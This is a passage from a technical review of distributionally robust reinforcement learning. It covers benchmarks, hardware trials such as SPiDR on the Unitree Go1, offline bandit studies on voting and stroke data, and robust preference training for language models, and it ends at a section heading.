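Gu and colleagues built Robust-Gymnasium mainly to provide a wide choice of tests. It has over sixty tasks, nine of which have safety limits such as a maximum speed. Users can disturb the agent's observations, rewards or actions, or the environment itself, at every step or once per episode. The disturbance can be random noise, a fixed change or a change chosen by an adversary.

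One of these adversaries is a large language model that receives the task description, current state and reward, and returns a false state to the agent. A policy's score then depends on how capable the language model is, so it is hard to say how large a shift the test represents.

Gu and colleagues found that current algorithms often perform worse than expected on hard tasks, even when only one part of the interaction is disturbed. This agrees with the falling scores in RobustRLlib. However, the two benchmarks share authors, including Gu and Shi, and the earlier one evaluated only four robust algorithms.

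*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) is narrower, with six simulated control tasks and four algorithms. Each task has ranges for one, two or three physical parameters, and the worst case is over every combination of values within those ranges. For example, a humanoid's torso mass can be anywhere from 0.1 to 16 in the simulator's units. The ambiguity set is not rectangular, because the same mass applies in every state.

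This benchmark leaves out methods that sample only from the nominal kernel, such as RFQI. Zouitine and colleagues argue that these methods have a better mathematical foundation but perform worse because they cannot learn from transitions elsewhere in the uncertainty set. That is a good reason to exclude them if the designer has a simulator with adjustable physics, but a designer who has only recordings from a physical robot can't sample from the rest of the set either.

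The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium as promising but still new, with few users compared with general robustness libraries in machine learning.

### An earlier test that favoured standard algorithms

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) found that standard algorithms generalized better than specialized ones, which seems to contradict RobustRLlib's results. They tested the algorithms on six control tasks, each in three versions. The first has fixed physics, the second draws two or three physical parameters from a moderate range, and the third draws them from more extreme values outside that range.

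They compared two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two specialized methods built on them, RL² and EPOpt. RL² gives the policy a memory so it can adapt to the current environment. EPOpt trains on the 10% of episodes with the lowest reward. This approximates optimizing conditional value at risk over environments, which makes EPOpt the closest of the four to distributionally robust optimization. In the idealized version, an adversary reweights the environments and can multiply the probability of any one by up to ten.

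The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over the six tasks, for a simple network without memory.

| Algorithm | Trained and tested on fixed physics | Trained and tested on the moderate range | Tested outside the training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |

EPOpt improved PPO in all three columns and had the highest success rate in two of them. With A2C it failed almost completely, even on fixed physics, where there was no shift. RL² was hard to train, and its success rate did not exceed 46 per cent in any column. The conclusion that standard algorithms generalize better than specialized methods therefore holds for the specialized methods as a group, but not for EPOpt with PPO.

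Packer and colleagues' results disagree with RobustRLlib's partly because the two benchmarks define "standard" differently. The A2C and PPO agents in the middle column trained on randomized physics, which RobustRLlib would count as domain randomization, a robust method. When Packer and colleagues trained the same algorithms on fixed physics and then changed the physics, success usually dropped sharply. Both benchmarks therefore support training on varied simulators. Packer and colleagues also asked whether adding a special objective improves on that.

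EPOpt improved PPO on the three tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint, but made it worse on the three tasks with a small set of discrete actions. The hopping robot, one of the continuous tasks, succeeded nearly twice as often with EPOpt in the moderate range. RobustRLlib's main comparison uses only tasks with continuous actions, so it includes none of the tasks on which EPOpt did badly.

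Tuning mattered at least as much. Changing PPO's network to one with memory cut its success on fixed physics from 78 to 27 per cent, a larger difference than any gain from robustness in either benchmark's averages. EPOpt also made much less use of the same training data. It collected 100 episodes before each round of updates, so 15,000 episodes allowed only 150 rounds. In each of the last 50 rounds it kept only the ten worst episodes, so it learned from 500 of the final 5,000. That may be why it failed with A2C, which usually needs many small updates.

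The shifts also differed. Packer and colleagues changed only physical parameters, two or three at a time, and chose the ranges so that a policy trained on fixed physics would struggle in the moderate version and fail in the extreme one. RobustRLlib's main comparison changes one factor at a time and includes mild changes of 10 per cent, where its robust algorithms have their largest lead. Packer and colleagues also counted successes, such as walking 20 metres, while RobustRLlib averages scores. A policy that improves from 10 metres to 19 gets a higher average score but still counts as a failure.

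## Trials on physical robots

A simulated test covers only the shifts its developers thought to program. A physical robot differs from its simulator in many ways at once, such as motor friction, delayed signals and drifting sensors, and nobody chose these differences to suit a particular method. Hardware is therefore the stronger test, but its results are harder to explain because researchers cannot list everything that changed. Researchers also still choose the robot, the task and the floor, and they run few trials because a failure can break the robot.

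### A bound on the real cost

SPiDR, which kept most episodes within budget on the simulated drawer task, has also been tested on physical robots. Its developers, As, Qu and colleagues (2025), want a policy trained only in simulation to stay within its safety budget the first time it runs on the robot, which they call zero-shot safety.

Domain randomization with a budget on the average cost can provably fail even if every simulator is very close to the real system. In one example, the more rewarding of two actions leads to a costly state with probability 0.55 in every simulator, which is exactly what the budget allows. The real probability is 0.60, which is over budget. Domain randomization chooses this action however the designer weights the simulators, because they all have the same error.

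Their remedy starts from an upper bound on the real cost. Let $C_P(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ under kernel $P$, let $P^*$ be the real kernel, and let $P_\xi$ be the simulator with physical parameters $\xi$. Then

$$C_{P^*}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{P_\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[W(P_\xi,P^*)(s,a)\big].$$

The first term is the average simulated cost. In the second, $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next-state distributions, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. $L$ is here a Lipschitz constant of the long-run cost as a function of the state. As in the bound for one decision, a mismatch of $W$ in one step changes the future cost by at most $LW$. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ adds up these changes over the run.

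Suppose moving the warehouse robot by 1 centimetre changes its long-run cost by at most 0.05, and the simulated and real next states are 0.2 centimetres apart on average. With $\gamma=0.9$, the second term is $9\times0.05\times0.2=0.09$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the term rises to 0.99 because the same mismatch accumulates over many more steps.

A policy that kept a margin of $\gamma Lr/(1-\gamma)$ in its budget would be safe on the real robot if the distance were at most $r$ at every state and action. But the designer knows neither the distance nor $L$, because both depend on the real kernel.

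### Disagreement between simulators

SPiDR replaces the unknown term with a quantity that the designer can compute. From the same state and action, $n$ simulators with different parameters each produce a next state. The disagreement $v(s,a)$ is the variance of these next states, added up over all coordinates. Training then uses the penalized cost

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\kappa\,v(s,a),$$

where the designer chooses the weight $\kappa$.

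For example, suppose four simulators with different friction predict that a step along a straight aisle ends at 49, 50, 50 and 51 centimetres, a variance of 0.5. In a tight turn they predict 44, 48, 52 and 56 centimetres, a variance of 20. With $\kappa=0.01$, the penalty is 0.005 in the aisle and 0.2 in the turn, even if the robot touches nothing in either place. A limited budget therefore favours policies that avoid tight turns or take them slowly.

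The algorithm makes only a small change to ordinary domain randomization:

1. The program draws a batch of simulators with random physical parameters. For each of them it draws $n$ further simulators for comparison.
2. In each simulator of the batch, the current policy chooses an action, and the simulator returns a reward, a cost and a next state.
3. The $n$ comparison simulators compute where the same action would have led from the same state.
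4. The program calculates the disagreement $v$ and adds $\kappa v$ to the cost.
5. A standard safe reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy from the rewards and penalized costs, and the cycle repeats.

In three simulated tasks, eight comparison simulators were enough to keep the cost within budget, and using up to 32 lengthened training only slightly.

SPiDR makes the cost more pessimistic and leaves the rest of the problem unchanged, rather than solving the minimax problem. The reward is a plain average over simulators. Because SPiDR does not search for a worst kernel, it avoids the difficulty of finding separate ones for reward and cost. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, a 2026 paper on another robust method, describes the choice between rigour and scalability as the core tension in the field. SPiDR forgoes the exact worst case so that it can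 run with existing training software.

The safety guarantee holds if the penalty is at least as large as the mismatch term it replaces. To support this, As and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\max_{\xi}W(P_\xi,P^*)(s,a)\;\le\;C_1v(s,a)+C_2\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}}+\frac{C_4}{n}.$$

The theorem assumes that the real kernel and each simulator have a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ from the average simulator. The last two terms shrink as $n$ grows, but $C_2\varepsilon$ does not, and only data from the real robot could show how large it is.

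The proof also assumes that the simulators' predicted next states always differ by at least some minimum amount, which excludes the case where all the simulators make the same wrong prediction. If the warehouse simulators vary the robot's load but all have too much friction, they may give nearly the same prediction for a turn in which the real robot slips. The penalty for that turn would then be close to zero, even though it is needed there.

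### The race car and the Go1

The hardware trials used two robots. One, a remote-controlled car, had to reach a target in a bounded arena with three obstacles. Its cost was its kinetic energy whenever it hit an obstacle, plus 1 for every step outside the arena.

The other robot was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged machine that had to follow commands for speed and direction. A time step had a cost of 1 if any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range. Legs that move too far can hit each other, which can cause a fall or damage the robot. The cost was based on joint angles rather than falls because joint angles are easier to measure reliably.

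Each policy ran five times on the car or ten times on the Go1. On the Go1, every policy received the same sequences of commands. SPiDR's policies kept their average cost within the budget on both robots. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on hardware. The Go1 result was the same when the researchers used a different underlying learning algorithm.

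Staying within the budget reduced performance only slightly. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulator to robot. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward than domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the target.

Lowering the safety budget in training, a simpler remedy, reduced the cost on the real car but not enough to meet the original limit. The researchers tried budgets of 7.5 and 0, and with a budget of 0 the algorithm could not find a policy that satisfied it even in training. A lower budget adds the same caution everywhere, whereas the disagreement penalty concentrates it where small changes in the physics have large effects.

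The car trials also provide some evidence about simulators that share an error. The training model ignored the forces between the tyres and the ground, so the simulators' predictions could not differ in how much the tyres would slip. The penalty probably helped because the predictions differed more at high speed for other reasons, which favoured slower driving, and a slower car slips less. Other missing physics might matter most where the simulators agree and the penalty is therefore small.

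### How much the trials establish

The small number of trials leaves a wide range of possible failure rates. A policy that completes ten trials without a fall could still have a fall probability of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After five trials without a fall, the limit is 45 per cent. Pooling the trials of several policies narrows the range but does not show how the policies would perform on other robots or floors.

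As and colleagues also tested RAMU on the Go1. With its default settings, RAMU followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. The two methods had performed about equally well on a standard suite of simulated cart and walking tasks, so success on that suite did not predict success on the robot.

This difference is far too large to be chance, but it does not show that RAMU handles uncertainty worse, because RAMU trained in a single simulator with fixed parameters, as in its original software, while SPiDR trained in many. The researchers consider the single simulator the main reason for the falls and suggest combining RAMU with domain randomization, but they did not try this.

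The two methods also received different amounts of tuning. To choose $\kappa$, the researchers first found a range in which the penalty was about as large as the cost. They then tried the largest value on the real robot and lowered it until the measured cost came close to the budget. On the car, they reported results for weights of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and found that 45 met the limit with good performance. RAMU's settings were not adjusted this way.

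The zero-shot claim needs qualifying because the final policies, which combined safety with good performance, used information from the robot. If the initial weight is large enough, the first run is safe, and later runs only recover lost performance. But the designer has to judge beforehand how large the weight must be, which is the same problem as choosing a radius.

The bound applies only approximately to these trials because it requires the long-run cost to change gradually with the robot's state, and the Go1's cost jumps from 0 to 1 when a joint crosses its limit. The trials therefore support the penalty as a practical method more directly than they support the theorem behind it.

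### Grasping unfamiliar objects

An earlier method, DRAGEN, is closer to distributionally robust optimization but has no safety budget. Ren and Majumdar (2021) used it in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* to train a robot arm to pick up objects. Their ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of training objects, so it can include distributions with objects the robot has never seen. The robot's dynamics stay fixed.

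The distance between two objects has to reflect what matters for grasping. Two mugs of different colours should be close together, and two mugs with different openings should be further apart. DRAGEN learns such a distance as it trains the policy:

1. An autoencoder compresses each object's shape into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the shape from them. Another network predicts from these numbers how difficult the object is for the current policy. A limit on this network's slope keeps objects of very different difficulty apart.
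2. The program takes a sample of objects and changes their numbers to increase the predicted difficulty.
3. The autoencoder turns the changed numbers into new objects, such as a mug with a narrower opening. The program adds them to the training set and continues training the policy.

The program repeats this cycle 30 times. In the underlying optimization problem, $z_0$ is the list of numbers for a training object, $z$ is a changed version and $\tilde C_\pi(z)$ is the predicted cost:

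$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{z_0}\Big[\sup_z\big\{\tilde C_\pi(z)-\lambda\,d(z,z_0)\big\}\Big].$$

The expression inside the expectation also appears in the dual formula for a Wasserstein ball, but here $\lambda$ is fixed and the designer never sets a radius. In practice, the program stops changing an object once its predicted cost has risen by 20 per cent of the range across all objects. The policy therefore trains on harder objects than the original data contains, but nobody knows which Wasserstein ball it protects against.

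Ren and Majumdar tested three of the ten policies trained with each method on a physical arm, which tried to grasp 40 common objects with each policy. The table also gives the success rate in one of their simulated tests.

| Objects added in training | Simulated test, friction 0.4 | Successful grasps by the physical arm |
|---|---|---|
| DRAGEN's generated objects | 88% | 116 of 120 |
| EGAD, an existing collection of grasping objects | 83% | 109 of 120 |
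| Random combinations of simple shapes (domain randomization) | 81% | 108 of 120 |
| None | 75% | 101 of 120 |

The methods rank in the same order in both tests, and each of the three DRAGEN policies did better on the physical arm than every policy from the other methods. However, DRAGEN's lead over domain randomization was only two or three objects per policy, and all the policies tried the same 40 objects. Every method also succeeded more often on the physical arm than in this simulated test, so the common objects were probably easier than the simulated ones. The generated objects helped on a real arm, but the trial was not a severe test of robustness.

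A grasp here is also a single decision. The robot looks at the object once, chooses a position and closes its gripper, so errors do not accumulate over a run as they do for a walking robot. A failed grasp lowers the success rate but has no separate safety cost.

### Physical causes of failed transfer

Some transfer failures come from the controller's design, and varying the simulator does not fix them. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained policies for the Laikago, another four-legged robot, in simulation without randomizing the physics. The real robot walked using these policies without further training, whereas earlier researchers had failed to transfer similar movements directly to the same model of robot.

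Two design choices explained much of the difference. Xie and colleagues gave the policy an estimate of the body's velocity, and they set the motors to follow commanded joint angles with low stiffness. Without the velocity estimate, the robot often fell sideways. With stiff motors, it moved rigidly and reacted badly when a foot touched the ground at an unexpected moment. Both kinds of policy failed on the robot even after training with randomized mass, motor response and delay.

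An ambiguity set would probably not have fixed the first fault either, because a policy that cannot observe the robot's sideways speed has little basis for correcting it, no matter which distributions the designer considers in training.

With the original design, randomization also lowered the trotting robot's top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, although the robot already walked safely without it. Randomization did help with delays. Training with delays of up to 20 milliseconds raised the longest delay that the policy could handle from 17 to 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the robot. The actual delay was usually below 4 milliseconds, so the Laikago did not need this protection. Xie and colleagues recommend randomizing only parameters whose errors are large enough to cause trouble.

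The value of extra caution depends on how far conditions differ from those in training. In simulated tests on a Unitree Go2, *GRAM* (2024) found that adversarial training was overly conservative in familiar conditions but lost less performance than domain randomization in conditions far outside the training range.

The Laikago trials also cast some doubt on the explanation that RAMU's falls were due to a lack of randomization in training. A policy trained in one simulator can walk on a real robot if its observations and motor settings suit the task. The lack of randomization may still have been decisive for RAMU, which uses a different algorithm and was tested on a different robot, the Go1. A Go1 trial with standard training in the same single simulator would have helped to separate the effect of RAMU from the effect of its training conditions.

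Xie and colleagues compared how much disturbance their policies could handle in simulation and on the robot. The simulated figures are averages over three policies.

| Largest disturbance handled | Trotting, simulation | Trotting, robot | Pacing, simulation | Pacing, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added load | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
| Delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Uphill slope | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |
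| Downhill slope | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

The simulator predicted the tolerable delay well but overstated the tolerable uphill slope by a factor of about three and, for the pacing gait, the tolerable load by a factor of 2.5. A designer who measures a policy's safety margins only in simulation can therefore get some right and others badly wrong. The researchers tested only one policy per gait on the robot because they were concerned about damage. A policy passed if it kept its balance for more than 10 seconds.

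### From short trials to months of use

The papers on SPiDR, DRAGEN and the Laikago report only short trials. The trials show whether a policy still works when first moved from simulator to robot, but they provide little evidence about how it handles later changes, such as worn wheels, replaced parts or a new floor.

The warehouse robot's owner would also need a longer record to measure the risk in unchanged conditions. Distinguishing a contact probability of 0.25 from the robot's budget of 0.2, with a 5 per cent error rate in each direction, takes about 750 trips. Rare accidents require more trips, and showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one trip in a thousand ends in a fall takes about 3,000 trips without a fall.

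Both calculations assume that every trip has the same risk. If the wheels wear down over those 3,000 trips, a clean record may mostly reflect the months when they were new. The owner would need to estimate the present risk from recent trips alone, which would leave less data.

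## Tests on recorded data from changed populations and preferences

Organisations often have records of past decisions from several places or periods, which researchers can use to test how a policy handles a shift without deploying it. They train the policy on data from some cities, years or groups of people and evaluate it on data from others. The difference between the populations is real, unlike the one the builders of the diabetes simulator invented for their virtual patients, and a policy that fails the test harms nobody. But the records show only the outcomes of decisions people actually made, so researchers have to infer how a different policy would have performed.

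Most of these studies concern contextual bandits, which are decision problems with one step. The policy receives some facts about a person, chooses an action and earns a reward. A common way to estimate a new policy's average reward is inverse propensity weighting:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i\,:\,A_i=\pi(X_i)}\frac{Y_i}{q_i}.$$

$X_i$ stands for the facts about person $i$, $A_i$ for the recorded action, $Y_i$ for the reward and $q_i$ for the probability that past decision-makers would choose that action. The sum includes only those of the $n$ records in which the past action matches the new policy's choice. If one person in nine received an action, each match on that action counts nine times. The estimate is right on average if the probabilities $q_i$ are known and every action had some chance of being chosen.

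### Letters to Michigan voters

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, used data from an experiment on 180,002 Michigan voters before the August 2006 primary. Each voter randomly received either no letter (probability 10/18) or one of four letters (2/18 each). The mildest letter urged people to do their civic duty. The strongest listed the household's and its neighbours' voting records and warned that the neighbours would find out who had voted this time.

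The reward is 1 for a vote and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for social pressure that rises from 0.30 for no letter to 0.38 for the strongest. Si and colleagues set these penalties close to the average turnout under each action, so the average reward is roughly zero for every action. The policies are small decision trees that choose a letter from facts such as age, household size and past voting.

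The researchers trained a policy on 100 of 101 cities and estimated its reward in the remaining city, repeating this for each city. To choose the radius of a Kullback-Leibler ball, they repeatedly split the training cities into two groups and estimated the divergence between the groups. About 90 per cent of the estimates were below 0.2. They still call the choice of radius more a managerial decision than a scientific one.

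| Policy | Standard deviation across cities | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.099 | −0.110 | −0.069 | −0.036 |
| Robust, radius 0.1 | 0.099 | −0.101 | −0.049 | −0.022 |
| Robust, radius 0.2 | 0.090 | −0.079 | −0.052 | −0.022 |
| Robust, radius 0.3 | 0.086 | −0.068 | −0.041 | −0.019 |
| Robust, radius 0.4 | 0.086 | −0.068 | −0.043 | −0.020 |

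The robust and ordinary policies had about the same average reward across cities (0.039 for the ordinary one), but the robust policies did better in the worst cities. At a radius of 0.2, the 5th percentile rose by about 0.03, or about three extra votes per hundred voters.

Some of this improvement may come from the estimator. In an average city of about 1,800 voters, the standard error is roughly 0.034 for a policy that sends everyone the strongest letter, because only one record in nine matches the policy's action. For a policy that sends nothing, it is 0.015. In a city with 200 voters, the figures are 0.10 and 0.04. At a radius of 0.4, the robust policy sends almost nobody a letter. Its estimates would therefore vary less from city to city, and the lowest would be higher, even if every policy had the same true reward everywhere. A standard error for each city would have helped separate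 the two effects.

The preference for sending nothing follows from the shape of the ball. Suppose turnout is 30 per cent without a letter and 38 per cent with the strongest one, and both options have a net reward of zero. In a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.2, the worst-case turnout is about 5 per cent without a letter and 10 per cent with it. The worst-case reward is then −0.25 without the letter and −0.28 with it, so the robust policy doesn't send it.

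A fall in turnout from 30 to 5 per cent is a drastic change to expect from moving to another city. The opponent can choose it because a single radius has to cover differences in age, household size and turnout, and the opponent can use all of it to lower turnout. Mu and colleagues (2022) addressed this with a factored method, which has one radius for people's characteristics and another for their responses.

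Including costs in the reward also matters, because if the reward counted only votes, the policy with the highest turnout in the training data would also have the highest worst-case turnout, and the robust and ordinary methods would choose the same policy.

### A bound on harm in a stroke trial

Shen and colleagues tested their Wasserstein method on data from the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 19,435 patients. Their policy gives each patient either both aspirin and heparin or neither. The cost adds 1 for each complication within 14 days, such as another stroke, and 3 for a death. This is the closest thing to a safety cost in these studies, although the policy has no safety budget.

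The researchers created the shift in data from real patients. They removed from the training set a random half of the patients who were not fully conscious, so the test set had a larger share of severe cases. Under the trial's random treatment, the average cost was 0.28 in the training set and 0.38 in the test set. A useful robust method should compute an upper bound on the average cost of at least 0.38 from the training data alone.

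| Ambiguity set | Radius | Worst-case cost of random treatment | Worst-case cost of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler, factored | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Kullback-Leibler, factored | 0.1 | 0.374 | 0.368 |
| Kullback-Leibler, factored | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Wasserstein, smoothed | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Wasserstein, smoothed | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Wasserstein, smoothed | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.92 |

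The two smaller Kullback-Leibler balls give bounds that are too low. Every Wasserstein bound is valid, but even the lowest exceeds the true cost by more than 50%. Shen and colleagues obtained the radius of 0.03 by measuring the distance between two random parts of the training set. That distance reflects only sampling error, so they advise choosing a larger radius to cover a shift as well. Here, though, a larger radius would only have loosened an already loose bound.

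The same calculation usually fails for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The data contain 9,936 distinct combinations of patient characteristics, but the training set has only 4,340 patients, so two parts of the training set will rarely contain exactly the same combinations. This makes the divergence infinite. Si and colleagues avoided this in the voting data by grouping values such as years of birth.

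With a radius of 0.03, the learned policy treats every fully conscious patient and 80 per cent of the others. Its worst-case cost is lower than that of random treatment, but the comparison does not include the policy's actual cost on the test patients. Shen and colleagues used random treatment to check their bounds because the trial assigned treatment at random, which makes the true cost of random treatment easier to estimate.

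### Ranges of causal effects

A ball around the training distribution includes many implausible shifts. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (Avery, Pendse and Jensen, 2025) replaces the ball with a set of shifts defined by a causal model. The paper models each variable as a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, fits the model to each city separately, and lets the opponent choose any weight between the lowest and highest fitted values. For example, if a letter raised turnout by 5 points in one city and by 10 in another, the opponent may pick any effect in between. The user has to know, or learn from data, which variables affect which.

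The training data for the voting test came from five large cities. The causal method also received the characteristics of voters in five other cities, but not their votes. Its worst-case estimate was closer to the reward in the worst observed city than those of Si and colleagues' method or the factored method. But it was no better than either at learning a policy, and slightly worse at some sample sizes.

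Avery and colleagues explain why the two results differ. A shift in who lives in a city changes a policy's average reward, but it does not change which letter works best for a particular kind of voter. Only changes in how people respond to the letters can do that. A more accurate description of the shift therefore improves the forecast more than the policy. (A small decision tree is a partial exception, because it has to treat many different voters alike.)

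The worst of a few observed cities is also a weak standard. If five cities set the range, a sixth drawn from the same pool has a one-in-six chance of falling below the lowest of them.

### Prediction under natural shifts

Researchers have far more experience with robust prediction than with robust policies. Much of that experience is with group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the highest average loss among known groups in the training data. Its ambiguity set contains every mixture of those groups, and the worst mixture puts all its weight on one group.

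The early results were discouraging. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a collection of image-recognition tasks in which the training and test images come from different sources, such as photographs and sketches. When they tuned all methods with equal care, none, including the group method, beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, contains shifts between hospitals, wildlife cameras and regions of the world. The group method generally did not improve on ordinary training there, but it did help to detect toxic online comments, where the test groups were already present in training. This agrees with the mathematics, because the method protects only against different mixtures of the training groups, and a new hospital may not resemble any mixture of the old ones.

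Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong (2023) examined five tabular datasets, such as census records. The most common shift was in the relation between people's characteristics and the outcome, whereas earlier benchmarks had mostly tested changes in the characteristics themselves. Robust methods had no consistent advantage over ordinary ones. A designer who chooses the size of an ambiguity set by comparing two populations' ages and incomes could therefore miss the most important change, which is in how those characteristics relate to the outcome.

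Shen and colleagues mention another obstacle, citing a 2018 paper by Hu and colleagues. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, a classifier with more training errors also has a higher worst-case error in a Kullback-Leibler ball, so the robust and ordinary objectives favour the same classifier. The warehouse robot's contact cost has this form. If each trip counts as one decision, using a Kullback-Leibler ball can lead the designer to reject a policy, but it cannot change how policies rank by contact rate.

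These findings apply to policies only indirectly. Researchers can score any classifier on any record, because a classifier's output does not affect the correct label. A policy's action does change the outcome, and each record contains only the outcome of the action that was taken. A robust policy can also choose an action whose results vary less between populations, which a classifier cannot do.

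### What preference training protects against

Companies train large language models on human preferences. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these comparisons first train a reward model, which scores responses, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, its loss is

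$$\ell_\theta(x,y^+,y^-)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed earlier version and $\beta$ is a scale. The loss is low if training has raised the probability of the preferred response much more than that of the rejected one. Robust versions minimize the worst expected loss over an ambiguity set around the recorded comparisons. The language model is the policy, and the shift may be in what users ask or which answers they prefer.

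*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) places its uncertainty set around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and preferences. The Kullback-Leibler version weights each comparison in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the comparison's loss and a smaller $\tau$ corresponds to a larger ball. The Wasserstein version adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when the data change slightly. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies a total variation ball to DPO and to both stages of RLHF. In a batch of ten comparisons with a radius of 0.1, this method doubles the weight of the comparison with the highest loss and ignores the one with the lowest.

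Both reweighting methods are sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose a model gives the better response a 95 per cent chance of being preferred. A correctly labelled comparison then has a loss of about 0.05, and one with the label reversed has a loss of about 3. With $\tau=1$, the reversed comparison gets 19 times as much weight. If 5 per cent of comparisons are mislabelled, they receive half the total weight.

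*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 taxonomy of optimization models, lists systematically wrong preference labels among the limits of robust DPO. It also warns that the distance used to define a Wasserstein ball may not match how people judge similarity. For instance, adding "not" to a sentence changes few characters but reverses the meaning.

The extra caution also increases the amount of data needed to guarantee a given accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' bounds, the error in the robust model's parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, while the error for ordinary DPO shrinks with the square root. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for the robust model, compared with four times for ordinary DPO. They leave open whether a better analysis would close the gap.

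### Measured effects of robust preference training

Xu and colleagues built the preference shifts from automatic scores, rather than collecting preferences from different groups of people. In one experiment, they trained a small language model on preferences that rewarded mostly fear and partly anger in a text. As the test preferences moved towards anger, ordinary DPO did much worse, while both robust versions stayed stable.

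In another experiment, models were trained on pairs of objectives from a reward model, such as correctness and helpfulness, and tested on five objectives. The robust versions scored higher on all five, including those used in training. Robust training usually lowers performance when conditions have not changed, so the gains on the training objectives suggest that part of the benefit came from better training in general, for example from less overfitting.

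The third experiment used public capability benchmarks. The table shows the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with ordinary DPO and with the Kullback-Leibler version at two values of $\tau$.

| Test | Ordinary DPO | Robust, $\tau=0.005$ | Robust, $\tau=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Varied hard tasks (BBH) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
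| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Multistep reasoning (MUSR) | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The gains in mathematics and instruction-following are large, and the loss in multistep reasoning is 8 to 10 points. But these tests measure ability, and a higher mathematics score does not mean that a different group of users would prefer the model's answers. The comparison also leaves out the model from before preference training. Ordinary DPO may have lowered the model's mathematics score, and the robust version might score higher only because it lowered the score less.

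The values of $\tau$ are also extreme. At 0.005, a comparison whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's receives almost 500 million times the weight. If the program applies the published formula directly, it learns almost entirely from the comparison with the highest loss in each batch.

Mandal and colleagues tested a shift in the prompts instead. They trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on Unified-Feedback and evaluated them on HHH-Alignment and MT Bench. Robust training made the reward models more accurate on average, most clearly on reasoning, and the robustly trained language models also did better on the new datasets. This shift is closer to a natural one than a change in a reward model's weights is, because other people assembled the test datasets for their own purposes. However, no reweighting of the training prompts can produce the new ones, so the gain is an empirical result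 that the worst case over the training data does not explain.

### From one decision to many

Recorded data are much less informative about policies that make a sequence of decisions. In the voting study, the choice of letters did not affect who lived in the city, but a robot's actions determine where it goes next, so each policy has its own distribution of visited states. The policy also causes a shift in language models, though a milder one, because a newly trained model writes responses that nobody has compared.

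Inverse propensity weighting can in principle handle sequences, but it leaves few usable records. Suppose the warehouse robot's old policy chose its actions partly at random, and at each step had a 90 per cent chance of taking the action that a new policy would take. The two policies would agree at every step in only about 0.5 per cent of 50-step runs. Of 1,000 recorded runs, about five would count, each with a weight of nearly 200. The estimated contact rate would be about 0.2 if one of those five runs included a contact, and zero if none did.

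If the old policy never took tight turns at speed, the weight for such a turn is undefined, and more data from that policy will not help. The owner might have records from a second warehouse with polished tiles, where the same slow policy ran. They would show how often a slow robot touches a shelf on tiles, but not how far a fast one slides or whether it can free itself afterwards. A model fitted to the records could predict these outcomes, but the test would then depend on a simulator again, in the states where nobody has data to check it.

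## Counterexamples: why shifts outside the ambiguity set stay unprotected

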